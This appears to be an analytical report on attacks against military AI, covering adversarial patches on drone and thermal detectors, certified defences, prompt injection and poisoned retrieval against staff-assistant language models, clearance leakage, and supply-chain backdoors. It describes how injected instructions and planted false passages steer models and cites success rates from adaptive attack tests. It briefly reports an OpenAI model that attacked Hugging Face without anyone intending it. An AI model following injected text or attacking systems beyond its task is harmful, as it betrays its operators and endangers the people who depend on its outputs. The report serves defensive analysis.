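Attacks transfer in this way because models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to pick up similar patterns, including brittle ones. Attackers with no knowledge of the target did only 10 percentage points worse. Zhang and colleagues caution that the pictures in this collection are very similar, so the substitute may have been unusually close to the target.

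They also tried a defence in which the owner keeps spare models and swaps one in after a leak. It did more harm than good. Three models each trained on a third of the data scored 10–12% against an attacker who knew nothing, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it.

Attacks transfer less reliably between detectors of different designs. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, presents a heat pattern designed to hide people from thermal cameras. In digital tests, it succeeded 24% of the time against one detector and 86% against another. An attacker who does not know which detector a drone carries cannot predict how well the pattern will work.

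### From pixels to paint

An enemy must break into the network that carries the images before it can alter the pixels directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with that access can do more destructive things. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many and probably most attacks on AI.

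A physical attack doesn't require breaking into the system, but the pattern has to survive printing, distance, awkward angles and changing light. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured some of these effects with simulated drone footage. Their printer's colours were about 46% less vivid than the colours on screen, though this did not always weaken the attack. Making one pattern work on many vehicles from many heights weakened it much more. A pattern fitted to a single image made the model lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. This fell to 6.5% for a pattern that had to work across vehicles and heights, and to 3% for a printable one. Published pictures in which a vehicle almost disappears from the model's output may therefore show a pattern that works on only one image.

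The same study also tested an ordinary decal of the same size, a comparison that many others omit. Against the four detectors in the simulation, the plain decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the patch's apparent success. Anyone who tests a military model against patches needs this comparison, because otherwise they may credit the pattern with an effect that any sticker would have.

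The type of sensor matters too. A thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off, so a pattern that relies on colour has no effect on it, and radar responds to shape and material. Netting, foliage and decoys can work against human observers as well as models. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of 303 photographs of military vehicles under branches, nets and multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Most are close-ups in which the vehicle is plainly visible, but the covering hides the details that distinguish one type of armoured vehicle from another, so ordinary camouflage can cause a wrong label even when it fails to hide the vehicle.

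### The argument over feasibility

The case for serious concern is that researchers can fool models easily, using cheap materials. Comiter's Belfer Center report warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light, and listed the military among the five areas most immediately at risk. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), by Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested digital patches laid over large military assets in aerial images. A patch could hide a whole object from the detector while covering only a small part of it, and the paper called patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. *Generating Adversarial Patches for Physical Camouflage* (2025), from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, still described patches as a promising way to hide military equipment.

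Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than this research implies. In their scenario, US forces use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals to search for one valuable asset that the enemy is trying to hide. Their analysis left out decoys and attacks through the network, so their conclusion does not apply to an enemy who floods a model with false targets.

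For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from heights up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. When they inserted the patches digitally into test images, detection fell to nearly zero. At about 100 feet, the patches on the real Jeep sometimes made a model detect two objects instead of one. Above that height, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

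Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) were more negative in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a technical paper on what appears to be the same trial, finding no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The accounts probably differ because the team had designed the patches to create false detections and suppress real ones nearby, and splitting the Jeep in two does neither. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the image to about 90% of its size cancelled the attack.

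The RAND team inferred from these results that hiding something from a distant aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which no vehicle can carry. They added that even a patch that works in 99% of frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, often enough to track the vehicle. This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. In practice, neighbouring frames show the same patch from almost the same angle, so the gaps between correct detections could be much longer.

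The radar test used simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar images. With a one-foot reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the model's score for finding and naming vehicles dropped from 57% to 32%. Retraining on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The reflectors would also have drawn attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide. An enemy could transmit false radar signals instead, but this would exploit the radar itself and could fool human analysts too, so the study did not count it as a new AI weakness.

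For intercepted speech, the team compared a calculated attack with crude distortions. A model correctly identified speakers in Mandarin recordings 82% of the time. The calculated attack reduced this to 70%, added static reduced it to 56%, and a slightly lower sampling rate, which listeners did not notice, reduced it to 32%. The comparison favours the crude methods because other researchers had designed the calculated attack to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues also cite a newer attack that succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, though in quiet laboratories. They thought attacks on speech might be approaching practical use.

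### How far RAND's conclusion reaches

The RAND report gives high knowledge requirements as one reason attacks are impractical, but in its own image test, attackers with none of that knowledge still cut accuracy from 73% to 18%. The argument that attacks are impractical therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to put a working pattern in front of a sensor.

The Jeep trial is weaker evidence on that point than it first appears. Hartnett and colleagues calculated that one of their patches would cover a square about 48 metres wide at the scale of the satellite images they built it on, but they printed it 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide, some 40 times smaller. They prepared only one of their eight patches for changes of size. The trial shows that a published method can fail badly outdoors, but a better-prepared attacker might have done better. Hartnett and colleagues doubted this, but acknowledged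 that their view was conjecture.

Distance is the larger issue. The report compares its trial with an aircraft at 25,000 feet looking at a target up to 250 kilometres away. Small attack drones come much closer, and at a few tens of metres a patch that fits on a roof can fill enough of the image to affect target recognition.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results at such distances. Posters of about one square metre on car roofs reduced a detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level from about 40 metres up. From a drone at 60 metres, confidence fell to 21%, 51% or 75% of normal, depending on the car and the light. Both heights exceed the limit of about 30 metres in the Jeep trial. Patterns laid around a car worked best in digital tests but were less effective than roof patches outdoors. However,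 the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, which was an older model, and lower confidence does not always mean a missed vehicle. Woo and Lee credit their table of field results to a 2022 study by other researchers, so the measurements may not be new.

The simulation by Shrestha and colleagues agrees better with RAND. Their pattern defeated a model 69% of the time from 19–30 metres, but only 4% of the time from 50–63 metres. It worked best from almost directly overhead and never from more than 60 degrees off the vertical. They also photographed printed decals on toy-sized metal vehicles at matching scaled distances, and none of 21 attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, and they warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles. Scale models are common in this field. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through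 Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used cars at 1:24 scale.

The success of thermal patches also depends on distance. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that a cold patch hid pedestrians from an infrared detector every time at 4.8–6 metres and over 85% of the time at 8.4 metres. Chen and colleagues worked mostly at 2–8 metres and found that the background also mattered. Their general-purpose pattern succeeded 94% of the time indoors, 82% in front of vegetation and 53% in a city. A pattern meant for open country succeeded only 31% of the time in the city. Their electrically switchable panel succeeded 82% of the time in the field and 56% in the city when it showed the matching pattern. These results could matter for a soldier facing a small drone in its last few metres of flight, but they provide little evidence about a vehicle seen from several hundred metres.

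A pattern also has to be practical to make and wear. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), many published designs are conspicuous or need colours that pigments cannot easily match. The paper's own designs resemble ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage and still make people harder to detect.

The countermeasures to machine vision seen in the war in Ukraine have been much simpler. By summer 2026 Russian forces were painting trucks with black and white stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Painting the stripes requires no knowledge of the drone's model. They make a truck look unlike the trucks in the model's training images, and Russian crews may have laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft for the same reason. Nobody has published a measurement of how well either method works. Infobae's *Cómo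 esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation from The Economist, points out that most combat drones still have a human operator, who is unlikely to mistake a striped truck for anything else.

The stripes fit RAND's argument that an enemy will usually choose the cheaper method. They also test its assumption that defenders can recover within hours by updating their software, once someone has found the attack and prepared a fix. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the drone's model would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint. Photographs already show a truck with swirls instead of stripes. Ukraine says it is adapting faster than Russia, but a force with the Pentagon's slow approval process would struggle to keep up.

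RAND's conclusion still looks sound for a moving vehicle viewed by a distant sensor. It is less secure for drones that come within about 60 metres, and the evidence at that range consists of a few tests with civilian cars, pedestrians and scale models. No published trial has tested a well-made pattern on a full-size military vehicle against a current military drone.

### Adversarial training and input checks

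In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while it learns and teach it the right answers. This makes the model harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images. In a 2017 experiment on the same collection of small pictures that RAND used, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT found that adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong digital attack from about 4% to 46%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95% to 87%. The method mainly protects against the kinds of change used in training, so Woo and Lee recommend including realistic patches as well as altered pixels. RAND's retraining with radar reflectors was a narrow version of adversarial training that had almost no downside but dealt with only one trick.

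Input checks are meant to disrupt or remove an attack before the image reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels in a way the attacker could not easily copy, which made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20%. They preferred to examine each image at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size often fails at another. This requires more computing and, if any disagreement between the results sends the image to a person, more work for analysts.

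Other checks look for the patch itself and paint over it, which risks erasing a harmless marking that the model needs. Some search for sharp, busy textures. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that smoother, printable patterns would be harder to find, but did not test this. A drone can also compare successive frames, since a vehicle that disappears from one frame and returns in the next should be checked again.

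### Several sensors

A printed patch that fools a camera does not affect radar, so combining different sensors is an attractive defence. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, also calls for independent kinds of sensor so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. Researchers have begun to design patches that target visible and thermal cameras together, but in a comparison by Chen and colleagues, one such design hid people from a thermal detector only 21% of the time.

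The rule for combining sensors affects both how well a system resists deception and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose three sensors each detect a missile launcher 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the system requires two sensors to agree, it will detect 97% of launchers and give false alarms less than 1% of the time, but an enemy who defeats one sensor will reduce detection to 81%. If one sensor is enough to raise the alarm, detection will still be 99% with one sensor defeated, but the false-alarm rate in normal use will be 14%.

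In practice, errors in different sensors are often not independent. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser ranging killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software changed her classification at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movements. The RAND team recommends that a military system keep tracking an object even when its label changes, so that an enemy who alters the label does not automatically erase the track.

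### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness offers what most defences lack, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large image models is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the label that the model gives most often. A small change to the image barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so a label with a large lead will keep it. The guarantee holds for any change smaller than R:

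> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

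A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly across them, the certificate covers about 0.003 per value (1.16 divided by the square root of 150,528, which is about 388). This is less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, three per pixel. If the attacker changes each value by 0.5, the total size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the certified limit. At 0.5 per value, the certificate covers changes to only five values, fewer than two pixels. Covering the whole patch with the same pA and pB would require noise with σ of about 19, which would make the image unrecognisable.

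Even the small guarantee lowers accuracy and requires a lot of computation. On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories, an ordinary model of the kind Cohen and colleagues used gets about 76% right. With σ = 0.5, their smoothed version got 57% right and could certify a correct answer against changes of size 1 for only 37% of images. They used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, far more than a small drone could process in flight.

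Certificates designed for patches assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but can change it in any way. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues at Princeton published in 2022, covers different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the label stays the same. Because at least one of the covers will hide the patch, the method can guarantee some answers however strong the pattern is. It classified 84% of ImageNet images correctly and certified 62% against a single square patch covering up to 2% of the image. That result does not extend to larger changes, which can include a roof poster seen from a nearby drone or paint covering a whole vehicle.

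### What GARD left behind

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to find defences that would work against many attacks at once. The programme, which finished around 2024, is best known for its public testing tools. Armory is a testbed that runs attacks and defences under repeatable conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started and later expanded with GARD money, is a software library of published attacks and defences. Hartnett and colleagues used it to make their Jeep patches. APRICOT is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, so developers can test a defence on real prints without making their own. Google researchers contributed teaching material on how to evaluate defences.

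GARD did not produce a general guarantee, but narrower guarantees have improved. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues placed a ready-made noise-removal model in front of an image classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet pictures against changes of size 0.5. Cohen's team had certified 49% three years earlier. This is a large gain against invisible changes, but 0.5 is only about 1% of the 43 in the patch example.

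Work on patches has moved towards more demanding tests. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who found that how well a defence locates a patch does not reliably indicate whether the detector will recover the hidden object. DARPA's later SABER programme extends testing from single models to complete battlefield systems.

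## Manipulating language models used for planning and intelligence

Anyone who can get text into the material a headquarters reads, such as web pages or captured documents, can try to manipulate the language model that helps to read it. The attacker does not need to print anything, have a line of sight to a sensor or break into a system. The text also reaches the model exactly as the enemy wrote it, whereas a pattern designed on a computer to fool a drone's camera loses much of its effect when it is painted on a real object and seen through the camera.

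### How a staff assistant reaches an answer

A staff assistant is a language model with access to a store of documents. One example is ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon offers it for routine and document-heavy work, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*.

Suppose a planner asks such an assistant which bridges on a supply route can carry a 60-tonne tank. Software first searches the store, which might hold engineers' surveys, intelligence reports and local news. A common method converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the passages by this score:

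> similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a passage. q · d multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Dividing by the sizes of the two lists keeps a passage from scoring higher just because the numbers in its list are larger. The score approaches 1 when the two texts deal with the same subject. It doesn't depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true, so a forged survey of the right bridge can rank above a genuine one.

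The software combines the best matches, the developer's instructions and the planner's question into one text, and the model writes its answer from it. If the assistant is an agent, the model can also write commands, for example to query a logistics database or send a message. Ordinary software carries out each command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Hostile material can therefore enter the text through a stored document, a file the planner uploads or the result of a command.

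### Injected instructions

A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Developers mark which parts come from them, from the user or from a document, and train the model to follow the marks. But the marks are part of the same text, and following them is a learned tendency that no software enforces. With an ordinary database, a programmer can send commands and data through separate channels, so data that looks like a command is not run as one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument and warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

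Military documents make it even harder to separate malicious instructions from legitimate text. An operations order consists largely of instructions, and a planner may well want the model to act on them. A filter that deleted every imperative sentence would delete the order's own instructions as well as the attacker's.

Researchers have used hidden instructions to manipulate civilian AI assistants. ExecutiveGov describes one experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account and another in which the attackers took over a smart-home system. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. A single email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

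### Tests in which the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that try to help a model separate its instructions from untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model does not lose track of it. The tests used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for agents. AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept adjusting its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching, although without the number of attempts these counts don't show which defence is weaker.

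Even a 1% success rate would be worrying in war. If each hostile document has an independent 1% chance of manipulating the model that reads it, an enemy who gets a model to read 300 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since if one wording fails, close copies will probably fail too, but an enemy can vary the wording.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) used a language model as the attacker. Over hundreds of rounds, this model wrote attacks, examined the replies and revised its approach, trying to extract secrets that the testers had embedded. The testers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups, and every set-up that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret with their default safety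 settings on. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did so within ten rounds, while Claude took longer. All three developers have since released newer models, so these results are better evidence against relying on a model to protect itself than of today's failure rate.

Output filtering, in which ordinary program code checks each reply before the user receives it, was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That record suggests a true failure rate below about one in 5,000 for attacks of the same kind. The result may not apply to intelligence work. Code can reliably search for a password because the owner knows the exact characters. Writing a check for the substance of a secret report is much harder, because a model can paraphrase it, translate it or spread it over several answers.

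Adaptive tests also let the attacker see the model's replies, which an enemy often cannot do. Someone who plants a sentence in a news article, for example, cannot see how a Pentagon assistant responds to it. But an enemy can practise the attack beforehand, because the ChatGPT and Grok models on GenAI.mil are variants of commercial products that anyone can use. Attacks on image models often transfer to similar models, and attacks on language models may too, though the military versions' different settings could defeat some of them.

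### False evidence

An enemy can manipulate a language model by feeding it false facts, without injecting any instructions. For example, a forged article about engineers reinforcing a weak bridge contains no command, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not block it.

Wei Zou and colleagues measured this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They added five false passages for each target question to a collection of millions of texts, and the models gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. The researchers wrote the passages to match the expected question closely so that the similarity ranking would favour them. As in the 250-document study of poisoned training data, a large amount of clean text gave little protection. Corrupting a document store takes effect faster than poisoning a model's training, because a false passage can work as soon as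 the search software has indexed it. It is also easier to undo, because the owner can delete the passage.

Attackers can most easily manipulate these models through open-source intelligence, which comes from public material. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that the contractor Primer Technologies has advertised a system that generates targeting reports from such material. It calls such material notorious for inaccuracies and misinformation. Research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, cited by ExecutiveGov, found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian propaganda. A citation does not prove that the chatbot repeated the site's claims, and the research did not concern military systems.

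Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that military AI becomes more useful and more exposed as it takes in more data, which encourages armed forces to mix secret and public sources. AI also makes forged documents and synthetic images cheap to produce.

False evidence fooled human analysts long before AI, but a careful analyst keeps track of which source supports which claim. A language model can merge a secret intercept and an anonymous web page into one fluent paragraph, so the reader can no longer tell which claims came from which source. Ten websites that copy one invented story may also look like ten independent confirmations.

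### The Chinese merchant ship

In spring 2026, an unsupported conclusion from a chatbot nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to that intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the other published accounts draw on CNN's. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

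Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports and circulated the result. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials re-examined the intelligence and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war".

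The published evidence points to error rather than manipulation. None of the accounts mentions planted data or a hostile instruction, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the mistake a hallucination, the usual term for AI output that sounds credible but is false. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, so outsiders cannot tell how the mistake arose.

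Some retellings claim more than the evidence supports. Homeland Security News Wire uses the case in an argument about corrupted data, although nobody has reported any corruption, and says the supposed components were bound for Iran. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

The analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers who might have questioned a chatbot's answer received the kind of document they were used to trusting. An enemy who planted a false manifest would also benefit if the resulting analysis were presented in this format.

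CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information. Veteran intelligence officials added that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly and that younger analysts may trust it too easily.

### Leakage between clearances

An assistant can also do harm by giving a correct answer to the wrong person. If a special forces team has secretly inspected a bridge, the commander of the operation is allowed to read the team's report, but a supply clerk who asks about the same bridge is not.

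Access-controlled retrieval uses software outside the language model to keep users from obtaining documents they are not cleared to read. Each document carries a classification and a list of the groups entitled to read it. The search software checks the user's permissions and gives the model only documents that the user could already open, so the model cannot reveal a report it was not given. If a user's clearance changes, the new permissions apply from the next search.

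This arrangement fails if the assistant searches with its own broad permissions instead of the user's, or if it keeps conversations in a memory that several users share. It also fails if someone saves a summary without the original's markings. Several harmless documents can together reveal a secret, which checking each document separately will miss.

Training on classified material bypasses the document check. It spreads what a model learns from a report across weights that also store everything else the model has learned, and those weights carry no classification markings. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warned of "unique security risks".

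The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a change from earlier practice, in which generative models could read classified data to answer a question but did not learn from it. A copy of a model would train in an accredited data centre, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the models on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

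These rules mostly control who sees the data during training, not who may query the finished model. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, that staff could receive information above their clearance if the whole department used the same model. Khlaaf and colleagues add that an attacker can extract training data from a model's answers without access to its weights. Developers could train the model to refuse improper questions, but they would then be relying on the model itself to withhold classified data, an approach that failed in the April 2026 tests.

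Separate models for groups with different access would be safer, but the number needed grows quickly. With ten compartments of secret information, each of which a person may or may not have access to, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. The Pentagon could instead restrict a model to people cleared for everything in its training data, or train it only on material that all its users may read and provide the rest through retrieval.

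The main benefit of training, which Engadget mentions, is that models could give more accurate and detailed answers, for example by drawing on similar past situations that are not public. This is a reasonable argument for teaching a model general skills, such as how to read a type of radar image, but a weak one for training it on individual reports, because a search can supply those with their markings intact.

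### What the remedies can do

The entries in this table are inferences from how each remedy works. Least privilege means giving an assistant only the permissions its task requires.

| Remedy | Injected instructions | False evidence | Leakage between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what a hijacked agent can do | Limits automatic actions, but the answer is still wrong | Strong, if the assistant has only the user's own permissions |
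| Separating untrusted text from tool use | Blocks many unwanted actions | Little effect | Can stop an agent from sending secrets out |
| Source labels | Weak, if the model itself has to respect them | Help a reader to judge the answer | Let software enforce access rules |
| Human approval | Stops harmful actions that the reviewer can recognise | Works if the reviewer checks the sources | Too late, if the reviewer is the person without clearance |

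GenAI.mil already applies a strict form of least privilege, perhaps by accident. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who said in September 2026 that the portal offered no API access, so other programs could not connect to it, and that it could not work inside an email inbox. The official added, "I can't build agents," which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of 100,000 agents on the portal, unless most of those only answer questions. The official also complained that work which took 20 minutes at home with a commercial model took four hours on government systems. But the lack of an inbox connection also rules out an attack like EchoLeak, and the Pentagon will have to replace that protection if it connects the portal to staff inboxes.

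For agents that must both read untrusted text and act, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposes dividing the work between two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other reads the untrusted documents but cannot issue commands. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a secret to an outside address. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This is a small loss in performance for protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, although someone still has to write the rules about what is forbidden. The design also doesn't prevent errors caused by false information in the documents, so a forged bridge survey would still produce a wrong answer.

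Source labels are more useful to people and software than to models. Adaptive attackers defeated spotlighting, which is in effect a label for the model. Labels for readers could show which document supports each sentence and whether that document is public. They could also identify AI-written text even after someone reformats it. Such labels might have led an officer to question the ship report sooner. But a model can cite a real document for a claim it doesn't support, so someone still has to check the document.

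Human approval is an effective safeguard only if people keep checking the AI's output. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. Managers can reinforce this habit. Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that one of CNN's sources saw "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop for targeting would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

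However, people stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by going back to the underlying intelligence. Approval is therefore most useful when the reviewer has the original documents and enough time to read them. The time this takes conflicts with the speed that armed forces want from AI.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models inherently give adversaries more ways to attack military systems, and that the more drastic step of insulating military AI from commercial models may be necessary. Insulation would deprive an adversary of a public version to practise attacks on, but it would not prevent prompt injection, because a purpose-built language model would still receive instructions and content in a single text.

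### Agents that defend networks

The US Army wants AI agents to protect its networks. Its pilot programme, Project Griffin, would feed them data from network sensors and let them act automatically against intruders. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that the Army wants them because human analysts cannot keep up with the data and attackers increasingly use AI. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond alongside a human operator and might later respond autonomously.

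Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worries that vulnerable agents would make matters worse. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said. An OpenAI model recently attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face, which Sok called a reality check. Nobody had intended that attack, and he asked his audience to imagine what an adversary could do on purpose. An intruder can influence some of what a defensive agent reads, such as file names and log entries, so prompt injection is a plausible way to turn the agent against its own network. An enemy might also trick it into disconnecting healthy computers.

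The Army has asked bidders for a complete audit trail, adjustable confidence thresholds for different levels of response, a way to undo the agents' commands and a "master kill switch". The system must also follow the zero-trust model, which assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. The audit trail and the undo function should make mistakes easier to trace and repair, though undoing a command cannot retrieve data that has already left the network. Confidence thresholds are less reliable against a deliberate attack, because an enemy can look for inputs that make an agent confident and wrong. The kill switch would halt pending actions within seconds, but an operator must first notice that something is wrong, and the network already produces more data than analysts can follow.

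## Risks in the supply chain

The Army will buy its defensive agents from companies that depend on other companies for chips, software and models. The reconnaissance drone also depends on a chain of suppliers. Its maker may build only the airframe and do the last stage of training, and a fault from any earlier supplier can reach the drone.

Many organisations cannot see most of this chain. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), surveyed 18 people who were about to attend a workshop on the subject. They came from 13 organisations, including BAE Systems, Microsoft and Cisco. Of these respondents, 78% (about 14 people) had only limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, and 28% (about five) reported a change of vendor because of trust or compliance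 problems. Buyers with less expertise probably see even less, but the survey is too small to show how much less.

The study also identifies 11 "grey zones", where nobody clearly has control or responsibility. Several apply to the drone, including outsourced labelling, pre-trained models, open-source software and small field devices that lack the capacity for regular security updates.

### The drone's suppliers

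The risks in this table draw partly on Plexal and GCSCC's list of weaknesses. The last column is an inference from how each kind of evidence works.

| Supplier | What can go wrong | Evidence a buyer can demand | What the evidence cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Altered firmware (the software built into the hardware); a hidden design flaw; a halt in deliveries | Purchase records back to the factory; signed firmware that the drone checks at start-up | That the original design was sound |
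| Cloud hosting | Badly configured storage; an intruder or employee who changes the model | Independent audit; access logs; a list of administrators | That nobody misused a valid account, or that the settings stayed the same after the audit |
| Software libraries | A malicious package with a familiar name; abandoned code | A list of every package, with fixed versions and scan results | That the code has no undiscovered flaws |
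| Public datasets | Poisoned images, false captions | Source and collection date of each image | That the scene in the image was genuine |
| Labelling firm | Bribed or careless staff; unnamed subcontractors | A record of who labelled each image; a sample that two people labelled separately | That the two people did not make the same mistake or work for the same enemy |
| Pre-trained model | A backdoor; malware in the file; an undisclosed parent model | Training summary, parent model, results of backdoor scans | That there is no backdoor |
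| Updates | Malicious code in a genuine update; unexpected changes in behaviour | Signature, list of changes, test results for that version | That the supplier's own computers were clean |

Some of these failures have already happened in civilian supply chains, including in two attacks that required no knowledge of machine learning. Plexal and GCSCC describe ransomware that reached TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many AI chips, through an outside IT supplier in 2018. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to a public software repository. It imitated a genuine part of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and stole data from people who installed it.

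A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some common formats store program instructions alongside the weights, and these instructions run when someone loads the model. Formats that store only numbers prevent this and have few drawbacks, so buyers have little reason to accept formats that also store instructions. Number-only formats do not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor also consists of numbers.

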